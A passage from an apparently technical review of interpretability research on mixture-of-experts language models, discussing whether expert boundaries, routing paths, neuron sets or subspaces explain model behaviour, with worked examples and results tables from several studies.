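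For example, let the shared part be (3, 0) and let half the tokens add (0, 1) and the other half (0, −1). With the router rows (1, 1) and (0, −1), expert 1 gets every token. Changing the first entry of the second row from 0 to 1 makes the shared part contribute equally to both scores, and the work splits evenly:

| Token | Scores with rows (1, 1) and (0, −1) | Scores with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) |
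|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 and −1 | 4 and 2 |
| (3, −1) | 2 and 1 | 2 and 4 |

This is a reason to doubt that expert boundaries will follow the categories a reader notices first. If every token in a training batch comes from the same subject, balancing pushes the router to spread those tokens across experts regardless of subject. Wang and colleagues suggest this may explain why models lose experts that specialize in a domain when developers balance load over small batches, which contain less varied text.

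The proof leaves out the rest of the training objective, so the researchers expect real routers to weaken shared directions without removing them. The developers of gpt-oss-20b trained it with a balancing penalty. Its hidden states grew more alike with depth after layer 11, but its router's outputs did not, and the router responded weakly to the shared direction. Trinity-Mini, trained without such a penalty, showed no sign of this weakening. But its developers also used a different optimizer, and its hidden states did not grow more alike with depth, so the comparison can't isolate the penalty's effect.

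### Three cases that resist interpretation

Wang and colleagues then argue that routing is hard to interpret even though its mechanism is simple. In their best-known result, they took solutions to 30 math competition problems by 60 reasoning models, ran them through three MoE models, and recorded which experts handled 80% of the work for each solution. Two solutions to the same problem by different reasoning models shared about 60% of these experts, measured as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. For example, two sets of 20 experts with 15 in common have a 60% overlap. Solutions to different problems by the same reasoning model overlapped about as much, while repeated solutions to one problem by the same reasoning model overlapped far more.

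The result shows that the author's style affects expert use about as much as the problem does. It doesn't show that different networks organize their experts differently, because the 60 models only supplied the text and each comparison is between two texts inside the same MoE model. The effect of style is a difficulty for anyone who expects an expert for each kind of mathematics problem, but much less so for Herbst and colleagues, whose experts close LaTeX brackets or continue chemical names. The use of such experts should vary with how an author writes. The study also has no baseline in which both author and problem differ, so we can't tell how much of the 60% is overlap that any two mathematical texts would have.

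The second case compares prompts with the answers they lead to. The researchers gave Ling-mini pairs of prompts that, for example, asked for the same concept in plain or in mathematical language. The model used nearly the same experts when reading both prompts in a pair. During the answers, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others. With so few pairs, this mainly shows that routing on a prompt is a poor guide to routing on the answer. The answer's tokens don't exist yet when the model reads the prompt, and labels for experts might still work well on those tokens once the model generates them.

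In the third case, a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon activated the same experts in the later layers of gpt-oss-20b. In the last two layers, the researchers kept only the 12 of 32 experts that were most active on a single handwritten paragraph. This raised the loss on prompts from four subjects by less than 10%. When they added answers to the text, removing the other experts raised the loss substantially.

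They suspect that gpt-oss-20b starts most answers the same way, and that its last layers therefore prepare the same opening words whatever the prompt. The collapse did not appear to a comparable degree in ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, and *DBES* (2026), a benchmark of expert specialization, reports that in DeepSeek-R1 the expert choices for different subjects differ more in deeper layers. If late layers represent the coming output, labels based on input text will fail there, but labels based on the words an expert promotes might still work.

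### Does it follow that experts explain little?

Wang and colleagues conclude that understanding specialization is at least as hard as understanding hidden states, which nobody has managed even for dense models. That doesn't follow from the propositions. The activations of neurons and sparse autoencoder features also depend entirely on the hidden state, and researchers still use both to explain models. A summary can also be simpler than what it summarizes. One thermometer per room was enough to describe Simon's building, although many arrangements of heat produce the same reading. Wang and colleagues treat the many-to-one relation between hidden states and experts as an extra obstacle, but discarding detail can help if that detail doesn't matter to the behavior in question.

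Expert choices do retain a lot of information. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages using only gpt-oss-20b's expert selections. They needed a trained neural network to decode the selections, though, so the result is not evidence of a short explanation.

More importantly, both propositions are about the router, $R$, and neither mentions $E_i(h)$, what an expert does with its input. Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, show that experts with overlapping inputs can still make different contributions. In six MoE models, they fitted a set of 128 directions to the hidden states that each expert received. An expert's set was about as far from other experts' sets as it was from the directions of small neighborhoods within its own inputs, so experts don't divide the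 space of hidden states into clearly separate regions. But when the researchers held the route fixed in three of the models and added the selected experts one at a time, each addition clearly improved next-word prediction in 24 of 39 comparisons. The other 15 were inconclusive.

Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, tested whether knowing which expert produced an output helps to reconstruct it. They gave each expert in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own small dictionary of features. The dictionaries reconstructed 0.518 of the variation in the experts' outputs with the true pairing of experts and dictionaries, and 0.387 when they shuffled the pairing for each passage. Part of the gap is expected because each expert can write to at most a quarter of the available dimensions. Bistras and Johnson did not check whether people could interpret the features. Still, the boundaries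 between experts carry information about the computation, at least in this layer.

In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii (2026) builds a model whose router selects experts only by their similarity to the hidden state. Suppressing an expert labeled as geographic lowered the probability of geographic words by 23%. This is a counterexample to the idea that routing by geometry leaves nothing to explain about the experts, although these experts are far simpler than ordinary ones because each can write in only one direction.

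The experts also partly determine how hidden states are arranged, because their outputs feed into what the next router reads. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that adding noise to the routing shifts the model's next-word probabilities even when the text and weights stay fixed. Routing also affects hidden states through training. In *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts*, Chi, Dong and colleagues (2022) derived the correction that training sends back to a hidden state and found that one part of it is a weighted sum of the router's rows. They argue that this pulls hidden states towards the rows of the experts that process them. The derivation gives the direction of that pull but not its strength relative to the rest of the correction. Even so, specialization is hard to attribute to the representation alone when routing helps form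 that representation.

### Routers and experts learn from the same tokens

Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, offer a more direct reply. Let $R_i$ be the router's row for expert $i$, and let $w$ be any row of the expert's input matrices, $W_{\text{gate}}$ or $W_{\text{up}}$. When a token with hidden state $h$ passes through the expert, the gradients of the prediction loss are

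$$\nabla_{R_i}\mathcal{L} = \gamma\, h, \qquad \nabla_{w}\mathcal{L} = \delta\, h$$

where $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are single numbers. Both updates lie along $h$. Experts that the router did not select get no update from the token. Over training, an expert and its router row therefore build up from the same set of tokens, and the boundary determines which tokens those are. If this is right, the boundary helps to create specialization as well as reflecting it.

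Shared updates don't guarantee a match, because AdamW, a standard optimizer, rescales them entry by entry. Ahrac and colleagues therefore measured how strongly experts respond to tokens, using the length of $W_{\text{gate}}h$ and $W_{\text{up}}h$. In three models, selected experts with higher router scores tended to respond more strongly. The difference between selected and unselected experts was less consistent. The table gives the average difference, in standard deviations, and the number of layers where it was positive.

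| Model | Gate response, selected minus unselected | Up response, selected minus unselected |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | +0.471 (16 of 16 layers) | +0.292 (16 of 16) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +0.166 (48 of 48) | −0.014 (13 of 48) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.008 (22 of 40) | +0.281 (39 of 40) |

They also tested whether experts use the information that the router reads. They kept the routing fixed and, in one OLMoE layer at a time, removed the part of each expert's input that lies along its router row. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the loss by 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median for removing each of 32 perpendicular control directions. In the remaining layer, the loss fell slightly. In all but one layer, removing at least one of the controls was more harmful than removing the router direction, so the router direction is important to the expert but usually not the most important direction. The controls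 also weren't matched for size. A token usually reaches an expert because its hidden state has a large component along that expert's row, so removing that component probably takes away more of the input than removing a typical control.

Another result from Ahrac and colleagues is relevant to the second proposition. They trained two models of about 1 billion parameters, one with the usual balancing penalty and one that balanced the load by adjusting a separate bias for each expert. In the three layers they examined, the average cosine similarity between router rows was 0.57 to 0.63 with the penalty and 0.13 to 0.32 without it. They conclude that the penalty breaks the match between routers and experts.

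However, similar rows need not route tokens similarly. In the balancing example, the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0, while (2, 1) and (2, −1) have a similarity of 0.6. As the second proposition predicts, both pairs select the same expert for any given token, because switching from one pair to the other adds the same amount to both scores. The penalty also made little difference to prediction, with a training perplexity of 15.09 against 15.01.

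Their last experiment supports both sides. They replaced the trained router with one that keeps a running average of the hidden states each expert has received and sends each new token to the experts with the most similar averages, after correcting for load. Perplexity rose by only 2.6%, from 15.01 to 15.40, with the largest losses on rare words and on tokens near a boundary. At least at this scale, most of what a router learns therefore seems to be a grouping of hidden states by similarity, as Wang and colleagues maintain. But the experts and the hidden states developed together with those groups, so the router did not simply find groups that already existed. An expert that matches its group well can also be hard to explain, since tokens can have similar hidden states without sharing any property that a person could name in a few words.

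## The view that the explanatory units cross expert boundaries

An expert may be the wrong unit of explanation if the tokens that reach it have nothing in common that a person could name. Ye and colleagues propose expert paths instead, and Zhou and colleagues propose sets of neurons from many experts. A third proposal, from research on networks without experts, is to use subspaces, which are groups of directions in a network's activations.

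### What the router reads

Because the router's scores are $Rh$, the router responds only to the part of the hidden state that lies along its rows. To isolate that part, Ye and colleagues apply a singular value decomposition to the router's matrix, $R = U\Sigma V^\top$. This standard factorization gives a set of perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of $V$, that span the same directions as the rows of $R$. Projecting onto them splits the hidden state in two:

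$$h_{\text{vis}} = VV^\top h, \qquad h_{\text{blind}} = (I - VV^\top)h, \qquad R\,h_{\text{blind}} = 0$$

The router-visible part, $h_{\text{vis}}$, fully determines the scores. The router-blind part, $h_{\text{blind}}$, can change in any way without affecting them.

The example router with rows (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−1, 0) gave identical scores to tokens at (3, 4) and (3, −4). Both tokens have the visible part (3, 0) and differ only in their blind parts, (0, 4) and (0, −4).

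The visible part has at most as many dimensions as the layer has experts, which is 32 of the 2,880 dimensions in gpt-oss-20b and 128 of the 2,048 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Even within the visible part, a component that adds the same amount to every expert's score, like the shared part of the hidden states in the load-balancing example, doesn't affect which experts the router chooses.

Routers also seem to rely mostly on a few large entries of the hidden state. Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the 2% of entries with the largest average size. Depending on the model and layer, these classifiers correctly predicted the top-ranked expert for 31% to 78% of tokens, compared with 1% to 6% for classifiers trained on a random 2% of entries. Ye and colleagues infer that a single routing decision carries too little information to express a fine distinction, so any fine specialization has to build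 up over several layers.

They then trained probes on each part of the hidden state in six MoE models to predict the top-ranked expert in the same layer and in the next layer. The table gives the probes' approximate accuracies.

| Input to the probe | Expert in the same layer | Expert in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Router-visible part | 99% | 35% |
| Router-blind part | 67% | 65% |

Ye and colleagues describe this as a hand-off. The visible part controls the current routing choice and then becomes mostly irrelevant, while the experts turn the blind part into the signal the next router uses.

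The two parts differ so much in size that the probes are weak evidence for this account. In gpt-oss-20b, the blind part covers 99% of the dimensions. If two successive routers read unrelated directions, about 99% of what the second one reads would lie in the first one's blind part, whatever the experts did. An accuracy of 35% is also well above the 3% expected from random guessing among 32 experts. The blind part predicts the current expert for two tokens in three, although it cannot influence that choice. The two parts therefore carry overlapping information, and a successful prediction from one of them doesn't show that it caused the choice.

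Another measurement has a similar problem. Between adjacent layers, the visible part changes much more than the blind part, whose cosine similarity settles at 0.75 to 0.90. But each layer has its own router and therefore its own split, so the visible part can change even when the hidden state doesn't. Suppose the hidden state is (1, 1) in two successive layers, and the first router reads only the first entry while the second reads only the second. The visible parts are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a similarity of 0. The measurement therefore doesn't show that experts rewrite the signal, but it does suggest that successive routers read different directions, as the argument for paths requires.

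### Paths through the layers

If each layer sorts tokens by a different criterion, a few coarse decisions can combine into a precise one. Two layers with 32 experts each can distinguish 1,024 cases. To see what tokens with the same longer sequence of experts have in common, Ye and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text through gpt-oss-20b and grouped the tokens that had the same top-ranked expert in every layer from 8 to 16.

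Many of these groups join words with related meanings across languages. One contains "Exhibition", "Showcase" and two Chinese words for exhibitions. Another contains "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish word for fat and a Chinese term for blood lipids. A third contains Adidas, McDonald and the Chinese name of Lenovo.

Paths can also separate uses of a single token. Ye and colleagues plotted 500 paths of the colon through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some of the colons introduced a type in computer code, as in "a: int", some introduced a list or explanation, and some separated hours from minutes. The three uses formed visibly different bundles of paths. The plots place the experts in the same order for all three uses, so the layout did not create the differences. However, the evidence is only visual, with no measure of how much the bundles differ. The three kinds of colon also mostly appear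 in different kinds of text, so the paths may partly reflect the difference between code and prose rather than the colon's role. Comparing colons with different roles in the same document would help separate these explanations.

To test whether the visible part produces such groups, Ye and colleagues compared clusters of hidden states instead of paths, because only the visible part determines a path. They used k-means clustering to sort tokens into 32 clusters per layer, once for each part and once for the full hidden state. Tokens that shared a cluster in all nine layers formed a group. The researchers sampled 100 groups of each kind, discarded those that an automated scorer rated as uninterpretable, and counted the distinct tokens among ten examples from each remaining group.

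| Clusters based on | Groups that passed the screen | Distinct tokens among ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Router-visible part | At least 95% | 4.3 |
| Router-blind part | At least 95% | 1.1 |
| Full hidden state | At least 95% | 1.4 |

The paper's abstract describes the visible clusters as "substantially more monosemantic" than those of the full hidden state. The pass rates don't support that, because nearly every group passed in all three cases, and even a group of ten copies of the same word is easy to interpret. The visible part differs because its groups combine different words with a similar function. Paths are therefore special because they don't depend on features such as spelling and language, not because they are interpretable. Even the figure of 4.3 may overstate the variety, since tokenizers usually treat the capitalized and lowercase forms of a word as different tokens.

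Nine layers with 32 experts each also allow about 35 trillion different paths, millions of times more than the number of tokens in the sample. With a division this fine, tokens that share a path are likely to be alike in some way, so paths should be compared with other equally fine divisions. Clusters of the full hidden state are one such division, and they passed the screen just as often. Ye and colleagues also rely on earlier research for the claim that single experts are polysemantic. They did not put single experts through the same screen, so they did not directly measure the contrast in their title between experts and paths.

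A label for a path may also fail to predict what its experts contribute. In gpt-oss-20b, "overseas" and its Chinese equivalent 海外 follow the same path, yet the model usually has to continue one in English and the other in Chinese. Ye and colleagues found that information about language sits mainly in the router-blind part, which the experts process along with the rest. The same experts can therefore produce different outputs for two tokens on the same path. The path also includes only one of the four experts that gpt-oss-20b selects in each layer. Ye and colleagues did not force tokens onto other paths to see whether the output changed, and they call the effect on behavior an open question.

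### Sets of neurons from many experts

Zhou and colleagues divide experts into neurons instead of joining them into paths. They score each neuron by the size of its contribution to the residual stream on a collection of text $D$:

$$I_i^e(D) = \Big(\sum_{t \in D} \big[g_e(t)\, a_i^e(t)\big]^2\Big)^{1/2} \lVert w_i^e \rVert$$

Here $a_i^e(t)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in expert $e$ on token $t$, and $g_e(t)$ is the expert's routing weight. $w_i^e$ is the column of $W_{\text{down}}$ that the neuron writes to the residual stream. Suppose an expert runs on two tokens with a routing weight of 0.5 each time, and one of its neurons has activations of 3 and 4 and a column of length 2. The neuron's weighted activations are 1.5 and 2, so its score is $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 2^2} \times 2 = 5$.

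Zhou and colleagues studied six MoE models using nine groups of documents, which they call domains. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each have one domain of ordinary text and one of multiple-choice questions, and computer code has a single domain. They split each domain's 128 documents in half and, for each half, selected the highest-scoring 6.25% of neurons in every layer.

The sets from two halves of the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their neurons, depending on the model. Sets from different domains shared only 15% to 24%, and two random sets would share about 6%. The gap remained when the researchers counted only the 6 to 11 tokens per model that appeared in every group. The same common words therefore involve different neurons depending on the text around them.

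Next, they asked how these neurons are distributed over experts. They kept only the neurons listed for exactly one domain, and compared each expert's mix of domains with the mix in its whole layer. Suppose an expert holds 50 such neurons, 20 of them medical, while medical neurons make up 10% of those in the whole layer. The expert's medical share is 40%, four times the layer's, so the expert is enriched for medicine. The table gives averages for each model. The last column shows how closely an expert's enrichment for a domain tracks the router's tendency to send it that domain's tokens, measured on the other half of the documents.

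| Model | Overlap, same domain | Overlap, different domains | Experts enriched for a domain | Their share of its exclusive neurons | Correlation with routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66% | 16% | 16% | 83% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% | 20% | 14% | 83% | 0.57 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66% | 19% | 13% | 83% | 0.57 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 70% | 19% | 18% | 83% | 0.65 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 58% | 15% | 23% | 66% | 0.37 |
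| OLMoE | 74% | 24% | 17% | 72% | 0.64 |

The boundaries between experts are partly informative. A sixth of the experts hold four-fifths of the neurons for medicine, but would hold only about a sixth if those neurons were scattered at random. The router also tends to send a domain's tokens to the experts that hold that domain's neurons. The paper's introduction gives slightly higher correlations, from 0.42 to 0.71, which match a version of the score that ignores the size of the routing weights.

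Part of this correlation comes from how the score is calculated. A neuron's score grows with every token its expert receives, so an expert that processes a lot of medical text tends to hold high-scoring medical neurons even if those neurons respond no more strongly to medicine than to anything else. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for the number of tokens, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.38. They remained positive in all six models but are too weak for anyone to infer an expert's contents from its routing with much confidence.

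In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the neuron sets for two halves of the same domain share 66% of their neurons. They would share 38% if each expert supplied the same number of neurons to both halves but the neurons were random, so the two halves tend to use the same neurons within each expert. Sets from different domains share 16%, whereas they would share 29% if every expert ranked its neurons in the same order for all domains. An expert that serves both medicine and mathematics therefore uses partly different neurons for each, and a description of the expert as a whole would miss this difference.

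An expert can also keep its role while its contents change. Zhou and colleagues followed OLMoE through its initial training and found a correlation of only 0.34 between the ranking of neurons at the start and at the end. Between successive checkpoints, experts' total scores were more stable than the scores of their neurons. The neurons' ranking often shifted noticeably even when at most 5% of the routing moved between experts. Labels based on routing could therefore go out of date without any visible change in the routing.

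Interventions provide some evidence that the neuron sets have a causal role. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, switching off the top 10% of neurons for multiple-choice chat questions cut the WinoGrande score from 70.3% to 49.2%. WinoGrande tests common-sense reasoning with two options per question, so the lower score is about chance. Removing the same number of neurons with low scores across all domains left the score at 71.6%. The effect was smaller in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, where the score fell from 75.1% to 63.9%. Damage to a matching task is also not enough to show a dissociation, which requires other skills to survive. Even in the smaller 6.25% sets, at least 60% of an average domain's neurons also belong to another domain's set.

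Pruning, which permanently removes part of a model to save memory, offers another test. Zhou and colleagues removed half of the neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the skills that remained depended on which neurons they kept. When they chose those neurons using eleven domains, the model solved only 0.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. When they kept the same number but chose them using just the five domains in which the model writes free text, it solved 63.4%.

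Yet whole experts are competitive as units for pruning. At 50% pruning in the same model, a method that removes entire experts averaged 60.8 points over eleven tests, against 52.7 for the better of Zhou and colleagues' two methods. In GLM-4.7-Flash, with three-quarters of the neurons kept, their best method scored 71.9, against 69.0 for removing entire experts. Each method used its own calibration text, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the comparison gives little reason to think that expert boundaries are arbitrary.

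Neuron sets are also uneconomical. A set containing 6.25% of the expert neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 neurons per layer, or about 295,000 in total. Like "stores birthdays", the label "medicine" lets us predict when these neurons contribute most but not what they add.

### Subspaces that no neuron belongs to

Even a single neuron may be the wrong unit. Suppose a network computes two quantities, $a$ and $b$, and has two neurons with activations $a + b$ and $a - b$. Removing either neuron damages both quantities, so the network appears to have no modules. But $a$ depends only on the sum of the two activations and $b$ only on their difference, so someone could remove either quantity along its own direction in activation space and leave the other intact.

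Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such directions. None of their networks are MoE models, so their results concern whether functions can be separate when the visible parts of a network are not. They multiply a layer's activations $h$ by a matrix $Q$ and divide the result into three blocks:

$$Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{res}}\,]$$

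The first block should support function A, the second should support function B, and the third holds everything else. To remove function A, they set $z_A$ to zero and convert back with $Q^{-1}$. They compare three kinds of matrix for $Q$. A permutation only reorders neurons, so each function must have neurons of its own. An orthogonal matrix can also rotate the axes, as in the example above. A general invertible matrix can stretch and skew the axes too, so the directions for A and B need not be perpendicular.

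They measure success with a dissociation index. It takes the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy and subtracts the larger of the two unintended ones, with a minimum of zero. In one experiment, small recurrent networks had to report either the motion or the color of a stimulus, depending on a cue. Both accuracies started at 0.872:

| Subspace removed | Motion accuracy | Color accuracy |
|---|---|---|
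| Motion | 0.508 | 0.836 |
| Color | 0.846 | 0.558 |

The intended drops average 0.364 and 0.314 and the unintended ones 0.036 and 0.026, which gives an index of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Only a general linear map achieved an index this high, while reordering neurons and rotating the axes both gave results near zero.

The clearest case involves recurrent networks with 256 neurons that had learned 11 tasks. Earlier researchers had concluded that such networks lack modules if their neurons use tanh, an S-shaped function. Saha and colleagues compared two of the tasks, one in which the network responds in the direction opposite a stimulus and one in which it reports the stronger of two stimuli. In the tanh networks, only 30% of the neurons had activity that varied at least three times as much during one task as during the other, compared with 74% in networks that used another function, softplus.

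In the tanh networks, removing the most specialized neurons gave a dissociation index of 0.00, and searching for a better assignment of neurons to tasks raised it to only 0.08. Rotating the axes raised the index to 0.37, and a general linear map raised it to 0.47. In the softplus networks, the index was already 0.59 using neurons alone. Networks that learn the same tasks equally well can therefore differ in whether the boundaries between neurons match the boundaries between functions.

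Saha and colleagues report a similar pattern in larger models, but with weaker evidence. In GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, they looked for separate subspaces for grammar and meaning, and used each to retrieve similar sentences. With a general linear map, searches using the meaning subspace returned the sentence with matching grammar only about 5% as often as searches using the grammar subspace. Reordering neurons gave no such separation. Most of the vision models they tested showed a comparable split between image content and style, although the ResNet family largely did not.

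These retrieval tests show that a linear map can separate two kinds of information, but not that the model uses them separately. For example, in the motion-and-color networks, Saha and colleagues used an established method to find single directions that accounted for about 77% of the variation in motion and 76% of the variation in color. Removing any one of them changed the networks' accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

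### Are these units discovered or fitted?

Researchers can't move the boundaries between experts to improve a result. Ye and colleagues had almost as little freedom in splitting the hidden state, because the router's matrix determines the split, but they chose the band of layers where they expected the clearest groups. Zhou and colleagues chose the domains and the cutoff for their sets. Saha and colleagues' linear map has 65,536 adjustable numbers for a network with 256 neurons, and the search rewards settings in which separate subspaces can perform the two tasks. During the search, they kept the version that scored best on a rough estimate of the dissociation.

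Saha and colleagues partly address this worry by measuring the index on 500 new trials per task, which shows that the dissociation doesn't depend on chance features of the trials they used for fitting. But if a flexible enough map could separate any two tasks in any network, it would also separate them on new trials.

Other controls test that possibility more directly. In the motion-and-color networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.261. Random maps that stretched the activations by the same amounts in other directions averaged 0.0009, and maps fitted to shuffled answers averaged 0.010. The search also failed, as it should, when one task was the same comparison as the other with a delay added; the best index in any setting was 0.052. The dissociations therefore depend on something in the networks, not just on the method's flexibility.

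The controls don't show that the division is unique. Two maps could score equally well but divide the activations differently, and then there would be no particular reason to treat either division as the network's own organization. The researchers also named both functions in advance, so the search can confirm a proposed pair but can't determine how many functions the network has. In the motion-and-color networks, removing the leftover block reduced both accuracies from 0.87 to 0.72, so the mechanism includes more than the two subspaces.

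For neuron sets, the held-out documents came from the same datasets as the documents used to select the neurons, so a high overlap could partly reflect the style of those datasets. The multiple-choice groups provide a partial check. Averaged over the four set sizes that Zhou and colleagues tried, two samples of the same subject in the same format shared 61% to 67% of their neurons. Samples of the same subject in different formats shared 35%, compared with about 17% for pairs of domains in general. Subject affects the overlap, but calling these sets "medical neurons" or "mathematics neurons" would hide how much the overlap also depends on format.

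A more demanding test is to define a unit using one kind of data and then predict its behavior on another. Saha and colleagues came closest with their vision models. They fitted the subspaces on photographs redrawn in the styles of paintings, then tested them on images that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The content subspace grouped these images by shape, as expected, but it also grouped them well by texture, as the style subspace did. Saha and colleagues attribute this partly to the broad texture categories in the test.

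## The view that boundaries explain only when training is designed to make them

Researchers can also design a model so that its parts explain its behavior, instead of looking for such parts after training. On this view, an ordinary expert may perform many unrelated functions because its designers chose its size, activity and training objective for efficiency. With more experts, sparser activity or a different objective, the same kind of boundary between experts could explain the model's behavior.

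Three designs test this idea, and they don't all make the same part of the network readable. A record of the router's choices helps explain what the model did if the readable part is the expert, but it helps much less if the readable part is a neuron inside the expert, because we still have to look inside each expert that ran.

### Monet: 262,144 experts per layer

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONET* that ordinary MoE models have too few experts for each to hold a single concept. Their own models have 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing that many separately would take a lot of memory. In PEER, an earlier design, each expert has only one neuron. Even so, Park and colleagues calculate that a model with 1.3 billion active parameters would need another 103 billion parameters to have a million of these experts per layer.

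Monet saves memory by assembling each expert from two halves. In the simpler version, a layer stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves. Any first half can join any second half, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 combinations:

$$E_{ij}(h) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i h + b_i) + c_j, \qquad g_{ij} = g^{(1)}_i\, g^{(2)}_j$$

The first half, $U_i$ and $b_i$, turns the hidden state into neuron activations, with $\sigma$ as the activation function. The second half, $V_j$ and $c_j$, turns those activations into an output. Two routers score the halves independently, and the expert's weight $g_{ij}$ is the product of the two scores. The layer needs 1/512 of the memory that separate experts of the same size would take. A second version splits experts vertically, so that each half computes half of the neuron activations and half of the output.

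Park and colleagues also add two terms to the training objective. One pushes the routers to use all halves equally, and the other rewards them for giving most of the weight to a single half.

The experts are not independent, because they share halves. Suppose the routers give first halves 1 and 2 routing weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and second halves 1 and 2 routing weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Experts (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2) then run with weights of 0.42, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.12. The routers can't select (1, 1) and (2, 2) without also selecting (1, 2) and (2, 1). Monet loosens this constraint by running several pairs of routers side by side, but each stored half still belongs to 512 experts, so no expert has parameters of its own.

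### Removing knowledge from Monet

To test whether experts hold separate knowledge, Park and colleagues assigned an expert to one of 14 academic subjects if the router favored it for that subject at least twice as strongly as for any other. They deleted each subject's experts in turn and measured accuracy on all 14 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They also ran similar tests on three other models. The table shows their average results.

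| Model | What they removed | Average drop in the target subject | Average drop in other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | The subject's experts | 2.7 points | 0.2 points |
| OLMoE | The subject's most active expert | 4.9 points | 2.2 points |
| LLaMA 1.3B (dense) | The subject's neurons | 2.2 points | 1.1 points |
| Gemma 2 with SAEs | The subject's SAE features | 4.2 points | 4.0 points |

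Deletions in Monet did by far the most selective damage, but the damage was small. The 1.4-billion-parameter Monet models answer about 35% of MMLU questions correctly, and guessing gives 25%, so an average deletion removed between a quarter and a third of the model's accuracy above chance. The drop ranged from 5.5 points in chemistry to 0.4 in the catch-all category "Other".

The baselines are also uneven. No OLMoE expert met the two-to-one criterion, so the researchers used a looser one for that model. They removed about 6% of LLaMA's neurons per subject, compared with 2.2% of Monet's experts. The Gemma result probably reflects SAEs' errors in reconstructing activations, since accuracy fell by about the same amount whichever features the researchers suppressed.

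A version of Monet trained on code gave much clearer results. The table shows the change in the share of programming problems the model can solve within 100 attempts.

| Experts removed | Change in that language | Average change in the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Python | −30.6 | −1.1 |
| PHP | −26.6 | −1.1 |
| Java | −20.4 | −1.8 |
| Lua | −15.7 | −0.6 |
| C++ | −15.2 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | −9.1 | −1.4 |

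The results include double dissociations. Removing the Python experts lowered performance by 30.6 points in Python and 0.8 in PHP, while removing the PHP experts lowered it by 26.6 points in PHP and 3.0 in Python. The researchers chose the experts from routing records alone, so here routing predicted which skill would fail.

Toxic language was harder to isolate. Park and colleagues removed the experts whose routing scores correlated with toxic output. Removing 4.1% of them lowered the probability that the model would continue a toxic prompt with toxic text from 0.93 to 0.77 and left average benchmark performance unchanged. Lowering the probability to 0.56 required removing 14.4%, which reduced average benchmark performance from 0.478 to 0.467.

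The expert is Monet's intended unit of explanation, but these tests remove many experts at once. An average subject is assigned 2.2% of them, or almost 5,800 per layer. The tests are good evidence that groups of experts are functional modules, but they don't show that any single expert has a short, accurate description.

The evidence for single experts consists of selected examples. One expert responds to the names of U.S. states. Park and colleagues label another "Bay Areas", which is less convincing because seven of that expert's ten strongest examples are the word "Water" in names such as the Portland Water Bureau. The researchers also had a Monet model describe its own experts, and it described the cartilage expert's concept as a thin protective membrane. They acknowledge that they have not measured how accurate such descriptions are.

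### MoE-X: readable neurons inside the experts

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* starts from the observation that an MoE layer is mathematically the same as one very wide feed-forward layer. If $z_i$ is the list of neuron activations in expert $i$, then

$$\sum_{i} g_i W^{(i)}_{\text{down}} z_i = \big[\,W^{(1)}_{\text{down}} \;\cdots\; W^{(N)}_{\text{down}}\,\big]\,\big[\,g_1 z_1;\;\dots;\;g_N z_N\,\big]$$

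The right-hand side is one matrix times one long list of neuron activations, most of which are zero because their experts did not run. The design keeps the layer wide and its activity sparse, which should reduce superposition and make the neurons interpretable.

MoE-X, the resulting model, changes two things. Its experts use ReLU, a function that sets every negative number to exactly zero, so most neurons in a selected expert are silent. Its router selects the experts that it expects to have the fewest active neurons. Running every expert to count them would defeat the purpose, so the router estimates the count from the mean and spread of each expert's input weights. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the resulting mean and standard deviation of the neurons' inputs, and these follow a bell curve, the share of active neurons is

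$$P(\text{active}) = \Phi(\mu/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Consider two experts with 2,048 neurons each. If $\mu/\sigma$ is −1 for the first and −2 for the second, the router expects about 325 active neurons in the first and 47 in the second, and prefers the second. Training also adjusts the experts through this estimate, which makes them sparser still.

The researchers tested the design on models trained to predict chess moves, because a chessboard provides 768 known facts to look for, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. "Coverage" is the F1 score of the best single neuron for each fact, averaged over all facts. "Reconstruction" measures how well one can rebuild the whole board using only neurons that indicate a fact with at least 95% precision. All the models use about the same number of parameters per token.

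| Model | Prediction loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet, first version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, vertical version | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Ordinary MoE | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
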